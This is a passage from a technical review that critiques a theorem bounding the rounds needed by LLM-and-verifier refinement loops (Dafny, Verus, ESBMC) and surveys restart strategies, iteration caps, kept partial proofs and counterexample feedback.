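The error is worst for the most capable models. At δ = 0.9, the printed bound implies that more than 99 percent of runs finish within three rounds, but no run can complete four stages in three rounds. The correct timeouts in the last column match the 99th percentiles that Dantas and colleagues report from their own simulation, so their data contradict their bound.

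The more general claim, that very long runs become exponentially rare, still holds after the correction. For any rate r between 1 − δ and 1, there is a constant C such that P(τ > k) ≤ Crᵏ for every k. But an engineer who accepts the model doesn't need a bound, because a spreadsheet's cumulative binomial function gives the exact chance of at most three successes in k rounds.

### Ninety thousand simulated runs

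Dantas and colleagues tested the theorem with 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each value of δ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In each trial, a program drew four random numbers from the geometric distribution with the chosen δ and took their sum as the length of the run. The trials used no language model or verifier, and took about 0.10 seconds of computing time in total.

The average length closely matched 4/δ at every setting. At δ = 0.5, for example, it was 8.012 rounds. Across all nine settings, 4/δ divided by the simulated average was between 0.9942 and 1.0043. This match was practically certain before the program ran, although the paper treats it as strong confirmation of the theory. Each random number averages 1/δ by definition, so a sum of four averages 4/δ, and 10,000 trials are enough to get very close to it. The typical random error is √(1 − δ)/200 of the average, which is less than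 half a percent at every setting. Errors of this size would produce the small differences the paper reports.

By the paper's criterion, the theory provides a safe upper bound when the ratio is at least 1. The ratio was slightly below 1 at four of the nine settings, which is another sign that 4/δ is not an upper bound. These results are still consistent with a formula that predicts an average, since simulated averages should fall on both sides of it.

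The reported success rate of 100 percent was just as predictable. The simulation counted a run as successful if it took no more than 1,000 rounds. Under the model, the chance that a run exceeds this limit is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ even at δ = 0.1, where runs are longest.

The program added four independent numbers in every trial, so the shape of the results cannot validate the assumption of four independent stages, although Dantas and colleagues also conclude that it does. If the program had added five, the results would have matched 5/δ equally well, and the same reasoning would have validated five stages.

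A simulation like this can still catch mistakes in algebra or programming. This one shows that the average for the simulated chain is 4/δ, not (4 − 3δ)/δ, and its percentiles show that the tail bound is wrong. But it provides no evidence about real pipelines, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of limitations: "validation with real LLM and application programming interfaces (APIs) is future work".

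### Three operating regions

The paper divides the values of δ into three regions and gives advice for each:

- Below 0.3 is the "marginal" region, where run lengths vary widely and a pipeline needs strict timeouts.
- From 0.3 to 0.6 is the "practical" region, which the paper recommends for most ordinary applications.
- Above 0.6 is the "high-performance" region, which it recommends for real-time and safety-critical systems.

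It also proposes estimating δ during operation from recent successes and resetting the model's context if the estimate drops below 0.3.

The standard deviation of the run length follows the formula 2√(1 − δ)/δ, which decreases smoothly as δ rises, with no jump or bend at 0.3 or 0.6. The main argument for these limits is that the simulation showed a "phase transition", a sudden improvement in predictability, at about 0.3. The standard deviation did fall by 38 percent between δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, from 8.86 to 5.51 rounds, but it also fell by 53 percent between 0.1 and 0.2, and by 37 percent between 0.8 and 0.9.

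Dantas and colleagues also say that 0.3 to 0.6 matches typical success rates in trials with two outcomes, and cite a general textbook on probability theory. They describe the region above 0.6 as near-expert behaviour and cite works on Monte Carlo simulation. Neither citation is for a study that measured how language models perform in a verification pipeline, so the two thresholds are best read as labels the researchers chose.

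A team could instead derive its own threshold from its budget. If the model holds and the team accepts a 1 percent risk that a run times out, it needs a δ of about 0.3 with a limit of 30 rounds, or about 0.42 with a limit of 20. A much lower δ could be acceptable for an inexpensive overnight job.

The recommendation for safety-critical systems also concerns only speed. In this model, a pipeline with δ = 0.2 takes more rounds than one with δ = 0.8, but both end with a program that the same verifier has accepted.

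### Where the values of δ come from

To connect δ to real systems, the paper lists seven values from other research, between 0.36 and 0.88. Three are inside the "practical" region and four are above it. The paper defines δ as the success rate of a single attempt, but at least five of the seven values measure something else, and these mostly make the models look more reliable than they were.

The value for invariants, 0.780, appears as a "first-attempt" rate, but in the study by Akhond and colleagues, 78 percent is the share of problems for which GPT-4o wrote at least one correct invariant in 50 responses, using a prompt with instructions and solved examples. The figure also excludes the 53 percent of prompts that were too long for the model. Ten responses were enough for 57 percent of the problems. The average success rate of a single response was therefore at most about 57 percent and could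 have been as low as 6 percent. At these rates, 4/δ would be between 7 and 70 rounds, compared with 5 for δ = 0.78.

Another "first-attempt" value, 0.360 for CodeLlama-34b, comes from *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* (Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2023). That paper's comparison of models allowed 15 responses per program, and *The 4/δ Bound* also mentions 15 candidates in its entry for the value. If all programs were equally difficult, a 36 percent success rate within 15 responses would imply a success rate of only about 3 percent per response.

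Two more values come from Baldur, the system that writes whole Isabelle proofs. The paper lists 0.479 as Baldur's single-attempt rate, but First and colleagues report 47.9 percent for 64 attempts per theorem. Judging from their figures, a smaller version of the model proved about 21 percent with one attempt. The other value, 0.657, is the combined score of Baldur and Thor, not a single-attempt rate for either.

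The value 0.790 comes from *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which describes AutoSpec, a system unrelated to the later Lean benchmark of the same name. AutoSpec generates specifications over several rounds and checks the candidates in each one. By the end of these rounds, it had verified 79 percent of the programs. Using that figure as δ treats the success rate of the whole refinement loop as the chance of success in a single round.

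One value, 0.543, is a single-attempt rate. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (Gong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 tried to repair security weaknesses in Python programs it had written, and about 54 percent of its first repairs succeeded. But the researchers judged the repairs by manual review and with CodeQL and Bandit, which scan code for known kinds of weakness, rather than with a formal verifier. The task was also not one of the four stages in the theorem. Dantas and colleagues list measuring δ separately for stages such as code generation and invariant synthesis among their next steps.

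## Do real refinement loops behave as the theorem assumes?

The 4/δ theorem assumes that a run completes four stages in order, at most one per round, without going back, and that every round succeeds with the same chance δ. No published study seems to have fitted this model to logged runs of a real pipeline. But several studies report round-by-round results for other reasons, so most of the assumptions can be checked separately.

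### One stage per round

The chain cannot finish in fewer than four rounds, but many real runs do. The pipeline in *SkillForge*, which uses GPT-5.5 to write Dafny programs from English descriptions, verified 127 of 178 programs in the first round. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* that one run of FORGE, their pipeline for robot controllers, failed all three verifiers and preliminary checks on the Java source in round one, then passed everything in round two.

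In both systems the model submits a whole program each round, so a good submission can complete every stage at once. The theorem would fit better if it counted attempts at single stages instead of rounds, but the stages are hard to tell apart in practice. Dantas and colleagues give no test for when code generation is complete. Dafny and Verus check loop invariants with the same solver that proves everything else, so one verifier result usually determines whether the last two stages are both complete.

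The other formula in their paper, 4/δ − 3, does let one round pass through several stages, so a program succeeds in the first round with probability δ⁴. SkillForge verified 127 of 178 programs in the first round, which gives δ = 0.92 and a predicted average of 1.35 rounds. The 163 programs it verified in total took 1.36 rounds on average, according to its counts for each round (its summary gives 1.8, which the counts don't support). That average is close to the prediction, but it excludes the programs SkillForge failed to verify, which are the ones that matter for a timeout. With δ = 0.92, about one program in 6,000 would still be unverified after five rounds, but SkillForge left 15 of 178 unverified.

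The stages also differ in difficulty. *AlgoVeri* tracks Gemini-3 Flash's errors over 15 repair rounds on textbook algorithms. In Dafny, the model fixed most syntax and type errors within the first few rounds and then mostly failed on proofs. In Verus, syntax and type errors stayed common through all 15 rounds, probably because Verus adds its own rules to Rust's already strict syntax.

The formula is easy to adapt when the stages have different chances of success. The average number of rounds becomes 1/δ₁ + 1/δ₂ + 1/δ₃ + 1/δ₄, where each δ is the chance of passing that stage in a given round. If the chances are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a run takes 14.2 rounds on average, 10 of them in the last stage. Using the average chance of 0.6 for every stage would give only 6.7 rounds.

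### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Differences between tasks cause larger errors in the prediction. Suppose half of a team's tasks have δ = 0.9 and the other half 0.05. The average δ is 0.475, for which the theorem predicts 8.4 rounds. But the easy tasks take 4.4 rounds on average and the hard ones 80, so the true mean is 42.2. Using the average δ always underestimates the mean when tasks differ, because 1/δ rises steeply near zero and the hard tasks add more rounds than the easy ones save. If any kind of task has δ = 0, the mean is infinite.

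AlgoVeri's results show that tasks do differ this much. The open model GPT-OSS-120B worked on 77 Dafny tasks in chains of up to 15 rounds, and on average 21 percent of chains ended in a program that Dafny accepted. If all tasks were equally hard, ten chains per task would solve 1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰, or about 91 percent, of them, which is 70 tasks. The model solved 34. For Qwen3-235B, the same calculation gives 95 percent, but the model solved 32 percent. Most of the extra chains went to tasks that the models had already solved or would never solve.

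*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a formula for this. Each problem i has its own chance pᵢ of being solved on a single attempt, so the share of problems solved within k attempts is 1 − E[(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ], where E is the average over problems. How fast this share approaches 100 percent depends mostly on how many problems have a pᵢ close to zero.

Suppose, for example, that δ varies evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, with an average of 0.5. The number of successes in k rounds is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to k. A run needs four successes to finish, so the share of unfinished runs is 4/(k + 1) once k is at least 3. Half the runs finish within 7 rounds, about as expected for δ = 0.5. But 22 percent are still going after 17 rounds, a timeout that would cut off no more than 1 percent of runs if every task had δ = 0.5. The share drops to 1 percent only after 399 rounds. Every run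 still finishes with probability 1, as the theorem states, but the mean number of rounds is infinite.

Whether real benchmarks are like this depends on their hardest tasks. Suppose the density of tasks near δ = 0 is proportional to δ^(b−1), where b = 1 is the even spread just described. The mean number of rounds is infinite if b is 1 or less. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that, in repeated sampling, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts, if and only if the density has this form. A team could therefore estimate b from repeated attempts before relying on the mean number of rounds.

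Most of the values for δ that Dantas and colleagues take from other studies are not single-attempt rates, and even a true single-attempt rate on a benchmark would not be enough to establish δ. Their value for one proof system is 65.7 percent. If every theorem had that chance of being proved in each attempt, 4/δ would be 6.1. But the system would get the same score if it always proved the same 65.7 percent of the theorems and never the rest, and then another round could not help with any theorem that had failed.

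The highest value, 0.88, comes from the AssertLLM system and has a different problem. It appears to be the share of generated assertions that parse and pass a formal check. At that rate, a task that needs ten correct assertions would succeed only 28 percent of the time, if the errors are independent.

### Does the chance fall as a run goes on?

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repair loses its effect. They gave 18 models up to six attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with unit tests, and fitted the curve

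E(t) = E₀e^(−λt).

Here E(t) is the effectiveness of the t-th repair, which appears to be the share of the remaining problems that it solves. E₀ is the share of problems that the model solves at the first attempt, before any repairs, and λ is the rate at which effectiveness declines. The curve fitted very well (R² of at least 0.9) for 13 models and poorly for three. There was no decline to fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it solved everything within about two attempts.

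For the 13 models with good fits, λ was between 0.46 and 1.33, so each repair was 26 to 63 percent as effective as the one before. The decline was slowest for Qwen2.5-Coder. On its fitted curve, the chance drops from 76 percent at the first attempt to 48 percent at the second and 30 percent at the third.

A decline like this breaks the theorem's first guarantee as well as its average. Take a single stage where the chance starts at 0.5 and halves after every failure. The chance that the run never succeeds is

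(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29,

although every round has a chance above zero. If all four stages began at 0.5 and declined in this way, 74 percent of runs would never finish. For success to be certain in the long run, the chances have to add up to infinity (or one of them has to be 1). A fixed δ above zero satisfies this condition, but an exponentially falling one doesn't.

HumanEval checks code with tests rather than proofs, and most of these models are now old. There is less evidence from formal verifiers, and it is more mixed. The table shows the share of still unfinished tasks or runs that each round completed. It includes *EvidenT* (2026), which has no formal verifier but uses similar feedback. In that system, a language model repairs software packages that fail to build, and an external service rebuilds them after each attempt.

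| System | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillForge (Dafny) | 127 of 178 (71%) | 21 of 51 (41%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| FORGE (three verifiers) | 0 of 15 (0%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | – | – |
| EvidenT, GPT-5-mini | 63 of 219 (29%) | 32 of 156 (21%) | 23 of 124 (19%) | – | – |
| EvidenT, Qwen3-max | 32 of 219 (15%) | 11 of 187 (6%) | 14 of 176 (8%) | – | – |

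SkillForge's rate falls in every round, while FORGE's rises, probably because the model had no information about some of the translation's requirements until a verifier reported them. If FORGE's chance of success were constant, its 15 successes in 33 rounds would imply a chance of 0.45 per round, and all 15 first rounds would fail only about once in 9,000 times. An engineer who estimated δ from FORGE's first drafts would get zero and predict that no run ever finishes, but the runs finished in 2.2 rounds on average.

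A constant chance of success in each round does fit one result surprisingly well. In Serbanuta and colleagues' ten-round Verus test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 percent of the 50 problems in the first round. If that chance had stayed constant, the model would have been expected to solve 49.4 problems by the tenth round, with a median of two rounds. It solved 49, also with a median of two. But this result fits a process with one stage rather than four, and many other curves would also fit so few points.

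The model matters too. In AlgoVeri, GPT-OSS-120B gained almost nothing after the third or fourth round, unlike Gemini-3 Flash.

### Falling chances or harder tasks?

A falling success rate across a benchmark doesn't show that the chance of success fell for any particular task. The easy tasks finish first, so later rounds contain mostly hard ones. If each task in the earlier mix, with chances of 0.9 and 0.05, has a single stage, the overall rate falls from 47.5 percent in round one to 13.1 percent in round two and 5.9 percent in round three, even though each task's chance stays the same.

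Counts alone may not distinguish the two explanations. Suppose again that the chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, and that each task's chance stays the same in every round. The rates for successive rounds are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A set of identical tasks whose chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on after each failure would produce the same rates.

SkillForge's decline could be entirely of the first kind. Suppose each program has a constant chance of success, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters can be set to reproduce rounds one and two. The fitted model then predicts 8.7, 4.8 and 3.0 successes in the next three rounds, with 13.6 programs left over. The actual numbers were 10, 3, 2 and 15. A real decline would fit these few counts about as well.

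Restarts can help distinguish the explanations. If the chance of solving a task depends only on the task, clearing the conversation should make no difference. Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts with nine models, returning to the original problem once the fitted curve dropped by 50 or 80 percent and keeping the total at six attempts. All nine did better with at least one of the two restart times than with continuous repair, and seven did better with both. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from 72.6 to 82.3 percent. Some of the smaller gains could be chance, but at least for these models, part of the decline seems to come from the conversation history and not just from harder tasks.

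A pipeline's settings can also make a retry different from a new draw. SkillForge runs GPT-5.5 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so the same prompt is likely to produce the same failure again. If a repair returns an unchanged program, SkillForge therefore rewrites the body from scratch at temperature 0.3. The theorem assumes a 1 − δ chance of failure followed by an independent new try, which does not describe such a loop well.

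### What if a failure undoes earlier work?

In the theorem's chain, code that compiles once always compiles afterward. If every failure instead sent the run back to the first stage, the run would need four successes in a row, which would take 1/δ + 1/δ² + 1/δ³ + 1/δ⁴ rounds on average. At δ = 0.5, that is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 rounds instead of 8. The table also includes a milder case, in which a failure sends the run back one stage.

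| δ | No steps back (4/δ) | Back one stage | Back to the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 115 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

Failures that undo earlier work do little harm to strong models but may make weak ones useless. If such failures were common, the theorem's "marginal" region would be much worse than it looks.

FORGE is the best evidence here that real loops behave as the theorem assumes. In all 15 runs, every check that failed in a later round had also failed earlier, so no repair broke a check that had passed. Wei and colleagues point out that this took some care, because a repair may have to expose more of the controller's state to satisfy a Dafny postcondition, which gives the model checker FDR4 more cases to search. They therefore exposed only as much state as the proofs needed.

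Other systems can lose progress during refinement, as the damaged program in Ma and colleagues' `only_once` run and the broken builds in Vero showed. AlgoVeri's persistent Verus errors might also reflect lost progress, but its published error shares don't track individual runs, so the errors could equally come from programs that never compiled.

A run that sometimes steps back is still guaranteed to finish, as long as it can reach the verified state from every other state. This follows from the standard theory of absorbing Markov chains, though the average number of steps is different. The guarantee fails if a run can enter a group of unverified states that it cannot leave.

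Dantas and colleagues justify the Markov assumption partly on the grounds that language models generate text one token at a time from a limited context. But in a refinement loop, the state that determines the next output is the whole prompt, including the program and its errors, not just the name of the stage. Two runs may both be at the stage of finding an invariant even though one needs only one more line to complete its proof and the other has the wrong algorithm.

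A loop can also be memoryless and still get stuck. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked models to rephrase a sentence or translate it back and forth, giving them only the previous output each time. Some chains kept producing new sentences, but others ended up repeating a small set. This shows that the Markov property alone can't rule out getting stuck, but it doesn't show how often proofs get stuck, because rephrasing has no verifier to push the model away from a bad answer.

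### Re-estimating δ during a run

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that a model's performance may drift, for example as its context window fills, and describe δ as the model's "average effective capability". To counter drift, their monitor resets the context or raises the sampling temperature when the recent success rate falls below 0.3. A run with a changing δ then becomes a series of segments, each with its own constant δ. They also plan to model correlated stages, where a weak success in one stage makes the next one harder.

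The average capability cannot simply replace δ, for the same reason that an average over tasks cannot. The problem arises even within a single task when stages are correlated. Suppose that half of all drafts give the next stage a 0.9 chance of success in each round, and the other half give it a 0.1 chance. The average chance is 0.5, which implies a mean of two rounds for that stage, but the true mean is 5.6.

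Resets are more useful. In the example where the chance starts at 0.5 and halves after each failure, clearing the context after every second failure would restore it to 0.5. The run would then complete the stage with probability 1, in 2.4 rounds on average, instead of failing forever in 29 percent of cases. Adnan and Kuhn's restarts suggest that real resets can recover some of the lost effectiveness, but resets don't help with a task that is hard from the start. If a reset also discards the program, the run returns to code generation. The theorem's chain does not allow that step, so 4/δ would no longer give the average.

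The monitor also has very little data. In the theorem's model, a complete run contains exactly four successes. With a true δ of 0.5, a five-round window shows a success rate below 0.3 about 19 percent of the time, which triggers a needless reset. With a true δ of 0.2, a monitor using the same window misses the problem 26 percent of the time. A ten-round window would be more accurate, but the average run at δ = 0.5 lasts only eight rounds. Pooling rounds from many runs gives better estimates, but it again mixes easy and hard tasks.

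### Testing the model on logged runs

A proper test would run the same tasks many times. A team could choose 50 tasks with known proofs, so that none is impossible, and run each one 20 times for up to 50 rounds with the same model, prompt and verifier. These thousand runs would cost roughly $1,000 at the $0.92 per proof that Serbanuta and colleagues paid for Opus 5.5, or more if many of them fail.

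After every round, a script would save the program, the full prompt, the verifier's errors and the furthest stage that the program passes. The team would have to define the stages in advance, based on what the verifier can report, for example "does not compile", "an invariant fails", "only other obligations fail" and "verified". Jiang and colleagues already track proved obligations and errors over five rounds, but when a run ends early they carry its final state forward, which suits their averages. To estimate δ, the team would instead have to remove runs from the count once they finish, and keep runs that reach the limit as unfinished.

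The first step would be to use the logs to tabulate moves between stages. *MemoCoder* (2025) builds a similar table for Python repair, recording how errors change from one type to another. The theorem assumes that a run either stays at its current stage or advances by one, so every skipped stage and every step back would be evidence against that assumption.

The repeated runs would then help to distinguish a real decline in success rates from differences between tasks. For each task, the team could compare the success rates of the first, second and third tries at a given stage. Easy tasks dropping out could no longer lower the rate, although easy drafts of the same task dropping out still might. To rule that out too, the team could save some unfinished programs and continue each one many times, half the time with the earlier conversation and half without it. If the loop is memoryless, both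 sets of runs should succeed equally often.

Finally, the team could estimate the chances from half of the tasks and predict what share of runs on the other half will still be unfinished after 5, 10, 20 and 50 rounds. It would compare predictions from the theorem's single δ with those from models that allow for separate chances at each stage, differences between tasks, steps back or decline. Comparing average run lengths would not be enough, because a formula with one δ matched the average for SkillForge's successful programs but missed almost all of SkillForge's failures.

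## How can a pipeline be made to stop, and to make progress until it does?

A limit on the number of iterations guarantees that a run will end, whatever the model writes, so a team does not need the 4/δ theorem for this. The limit does not make a proof more likely, though. To do that, researchers have tried restarts, saved partial results, more precise feedback and early detection of impossible tasks, with mixed results.

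### Guaranteeing that a run ends

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proves that a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it always terminates. A counter goes up by one each round, and the script stops the loop when the counter reaches its maximum, whatever the other signals are. The loop therefore ends within that number of rounds, even if an adversary writes the drafts.

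An earlier version of the project made the much stronger claim that each revision is a contraction, a step that brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating such a step leads to a single final answer, by a theorem of Stefan Banach. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that such a factor exists for language models, and because the same prompt can produce different outputs. In the experiments, successive drafts became more similar on average, but the change between drafts shrank in every round in only about 5 percent of runs. Even a true contraction would not guarantee a proof, since a run can settle on a draft that the verifier rejects.

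Shrivastava also tested stopping when two revisions in a row had barely changed the draft's meaning. On 60 questions that required combining facts from several texts, this used 38 percent fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. This rule would be a poor fit for proofs, where a tiny edit can determine whether the proof succeeds. In the sum example, the last repair only changed `n` to `n + 1`.

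A simple cap is harder to set when a pipeline has several steps and a late failure can reopen an early one. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proves that multi-step agents terminate, assuming that a finished step stays finished. The 4/δ theorem makes the same assumption. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) drops it. In its design, a failed proof can send the run back to code generation, which restores the attempts the reopened steps had used. If each step has its own limit on such repairs, two steps can keep reopening each other forever without either reaching its limit.

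Their solution is a single repair limit, R, for the whole run. Every event then either uses up one of the R repairs or leaves that number alone and uses up an attempt. Neither can go on forever, so the run ends. If step v allows m_v attempts, the total is at most

(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … ).

Three steps of five attempts each, with R = 2, give 45 attempts, compared with 15 if no step can reopen. An engineer can work this out before the run starts. Bhardwaj and colleagues also enforce the spending limit during attempts as well as between them, and reserve part of the budget so that a stopped run can still write a handover note. However, when they checked their own work, they found six declared limits that nothing enforced.

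*Post-SQLFix* (2026), a system that repairs database queries written by language models, limits the number of revisions by requiring progress instead. It accepts a revision only if it lowers the number of rule violations. A query with four violations can therefore change at most four times, and with five tries per version, the model runs at most 20 times. The paper states that this guarantees halting but not success. The same rule would be too strict for Verus, as the 64-bit sum program showed, but a pipeline can save its best version and still accept revisions that are temporarily worse.

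### When to restart

*SkillForge*'s Dafny pipeline has a limit of five rounds and two ways to respond when repairs aren't making progress. If a repair changes nothing, the pipeline does the higher-temperature rewrite described earlier. If the number of errors rises for two rounds in a row, it is supposed to return to the version with the fewest errors. The paper's algorithm saves that version but has no step that returns to it, so it is unclear whether the tested system did.

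*SkillForge* verified 91.6 percent of its 178 programs, while a plain repair loop with the same model and number of rounds verified 73.6 percent. Part of this lead came from better first drafts. Among the programs that failed in round one, SkillForge went on to verify 36 of 51 (71 percent) and the plain loop about 27 of 74 (36 percent). The restart may explain little of the remaining difference, because SkillForge also sorts errors by type and uses a separate prompt for each. The researchers did not test SkillForge without restarts, but when they replaced the sorting with random choices, the success rate fell to 79.8 percent.

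Their analysis of a competing agent suggests that runs often undo their own work. They attribute 12 of 36 failures to oscillation, in which the agent introduced new errors and reversed earlier fixes, and another 10 to a context that was too long. These counts should be treated with some caution, because the agent's reported success rate of 82 percent implies only 32 failures, not 36.

A general theory of restarts already exists for Las Vegas algorithms, which are random procedures that may take any amount of time but never return a wrong answer. A refinement loop with a sound verifier is one of these. Let q(t) be the chance that a run finishes within t rounds, and suppose that a script starts afresh whenever a run reaches t rounds without success. One such run lasts t − [q(1) + … + q(t − 1)] rounds on average, because it continues into round s + 1 with probability 1 − q(s). The script needs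 1/q(t) runs on average, so the mean total is

(t − [q(1) + … + q(t − 1)]) / q(t).

*Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) uses this formula, from work by Michael Luby and colleagues, to choose when to restart the training of small neural networks. Restarting helps if, at some point in a run, the expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a new run.

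On a made-up task, 10 percent of runs finish in round one, 30 percent in round two, 20 percent in round three and 5 percent in round four. The other 35 percent start from a bad draft and never finish.

| Restart after | Mean rounds until a proof |
|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.0 |
| 2 rounds | 4.8 |
| 3 rounds | 4.2 |
| 4 rounds | 4.5 |
| 5 rounds | 5.0 |
| 10 rounds | 7.7 |
| Never | infinite |

Three rounds is best here, but anything from two to five is nearly as good, so a rough estimate of q would be enough. Restarting after every round is much worse, because on this task most successes need at least one repair.

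Restarts can also do harm. In the 4/δ theorem's chain, a run keeps every stage it completes, and a restart discards them. At δ = 0.5, restarting after eight unsuccessful rounds would raise the mean number of rounds from 8 to 10.8.

The formula also assumes that every new run on a task has the same chances as the last. A team that estimated q by pooling many tasks could be badly misled. If the 35 percent of runs that never finish all come from the same hard tasks, restarting them gains nothing. The team would need to run each task several times to see whether this is the case.

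If q is unknown, a pipeline can use Luby's universal strategy, which restarts after 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds, and so on. Its mean runtime is at most a logarithmic factor above that of the best strategy, according to *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017), but it may still be slower than never restarting, according to *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023). In a refinement loop, many of its early runs would also consist of a single draft, which suits a model like DeepSeek-Prover better than a pipeline like FORGE, whose first drafts all failed.

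### Keeping what the verifier has proved

Restarting discards the correct parts of a failed proposal along with the incorrect ones. An alternative is to split the proposal and keep the parts that hold. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert et al., 2026) describes VerIbMC, a system that does this for loop invariants in C programs, using ESBMC as its verifier. In one example, `x` starts at 1 and `y` can start at any integer. While `x` is at most 10, each pass of the loop sets `y` to 10 − x and then adds 1 to `x`. The program asserts that `y` is below 10 after the loop ends.

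VerIbMC first tries simple comparisons between variables and constants, without a language model. ESBMC proves `x >= 1` and `x >= 0`, but these don't imply the assertion. The model then proposes

`y == 0 && (x == 1 || y + x == 11)`.

ESBMC rejects this, since `y` can start with any value. A plain refinement loop would send the whole line back to the model. VerIbMC instead checks the two sides of the `&&` separately, discards `y == 0` and keeps the other side. That side holds at the start because `x` is 1, and after each pass through the program's loop because `y + x` is then 11. When the loop ends, `x` is at least 11, so `y` is at most 0, which proves the assertion without another call to the model.

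On 499 solvable problems, the full system did better than the language model and ESBMC alone, mainly with weaker models:

| Model | Model and ESBMC alone | Full VerIbMC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 342 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 352 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 382 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 431 |

The full system's scores are the best of three runs, so gains of two or three problems may be chance. The simpler version lacks both the initial search for comparisons and the splitting of proposals, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from keeping valid pieces.

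Checking pieces one at a time can lose useful ones. Suppose a loop repeatedly adds `y` to `x` and never changes `y`. The condition `x >= 0` remains true after each iteration only if `y >= 0` also holds, so it fails when ESBMC checks it alone. An older algorithm, Houdini, avoids this by checking all the pieces together, removing those that fail and repeating until the rest hold. Houdini always stops because every round except the last removes at least one piece.

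A second experiment isolates the effect of saved pieces more clearly. The invariant generator LORIS, from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, normally asks the model for a complete invariant in each round. Adding a store of valid pieces from earlier rounds raised its success rate by only half a percentage point with each of two models, but cut token use by about a quarter with GPT-4.1-mini and about 4 percent with GPT-4.1. Saved pieces seem to shorten runs that would have succeeded anyway, at least when the model already gets good feedback.

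### Feedback on the model's reasoning

LORIS usually produces feedback by checking the model's own argument. In the earlier example, the program changes `a` by one in each of m passes, and the model's invariants lacked the upper bound j ≤ m + 1 on the counter. LORIS asked the model to explain why its invariants were sufficient. The model correctly wrote that j > m when the loop ends, then substituted j = m + 1.

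A language model translated this step into the logical statement (j > m) ⇒ (j = m + 1), and an SMT solver showed that the statement is false. LORIS then gave the first model the wrong step and the reason it was wrong. This time, the model added the missing bound and left its correct invariants unchanged.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1 percent of all runs succeeded. Two earlier tools given the same model and time limit solved 414 and 409. Feedback contributed to 41 percent of the successful runs. For 140 of the programs, the first proposal failed in all five runs. But the runs that succeeded after feedback also had more attempts, and the researchers did not compare them with runs given the same number of fresh attempts.

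The translation into logic is unreliable. The researchers judged 90 of 108 sampled steps to be translated correctly, so LORIS will sometimes flag a correct step as wrong. This can waste a round but cannot produce a false proof, because a separate verifier, Frama-C, checks every invariant. LORIS also helps little when the model's analysis of the whole program is wrong. In one failed case, the model repeatedly tried to repair invariants for a branch that could never run. In another, it weakened or deleted an invariant that it should have strengthened.

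### Do counterexamples help?

Yang and colleagues' EXVERUS gives the model concrete values at which a proof fails, as in the list example described earlier. In contrast to Yang and colleagues, Pirzada and colleagues found that adding similar feedback, ESBMC's counterexamples, to the prompt did not improve performance and often made it worse, particularly with small models. They suggest that the longer prompt buried useful information. VerIbMC's prompt already listed the conditions that ESBMC had refuted, so the counterexamples added little information.

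The way EXVERUS uses a counterexample helps reconcile the two findings. For an invariant error, it copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the counterexample's values and uses Verus to check the invariants before and after a single pass. This filters out values that the language model got wrong. EXVERUS then classifies the invariant as false or merely too weak, generates five possible repairs and ranks them by how many counterexamples they rule out.

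This ranking helps predict which repairs Verus will accept. In a test on 187 programs that each needed one changed invariant, Verus accepted 158 of 245 repairs (64 percent) that ruled out at least one counterexample, but only 32 of 83 (39 percent) that ruled out none. Yang and colleagues also tested the system on 266 disguised versions of existing tasks, with renamed variables or added dead code. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 61.3 percent of them with Verus's own messages, 65.4 percent with unchecked counterexamples and repair advice in the prompt, and 81.6 percent with the full system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 86.8, 85.7 and 90.6 percent, respectively.

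So a counterexample seems to be more useful for testing new proposals than as extra text in the prompt. The evidence is incomplete, because the full system also had more candidates to choose from in each round. Akhond and colleagues' experiment with variable values also suggests that short counterexamples in the prompt can sometimes help.

### Recognising an impossible task

None of these methods helps if the task is impossible, but a pipeline can check for this before it does much work on proofs. The system proposed in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) first searches for a counterexample within a bound, using model checking and SMT solving instead of a language model, and starts on the proof only if it finds none. If the language model may change only the annotations, a single counterexample from a real run is enough reason to stop. For the sum function without its precondition,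 running the code with n = −5 would produce one.

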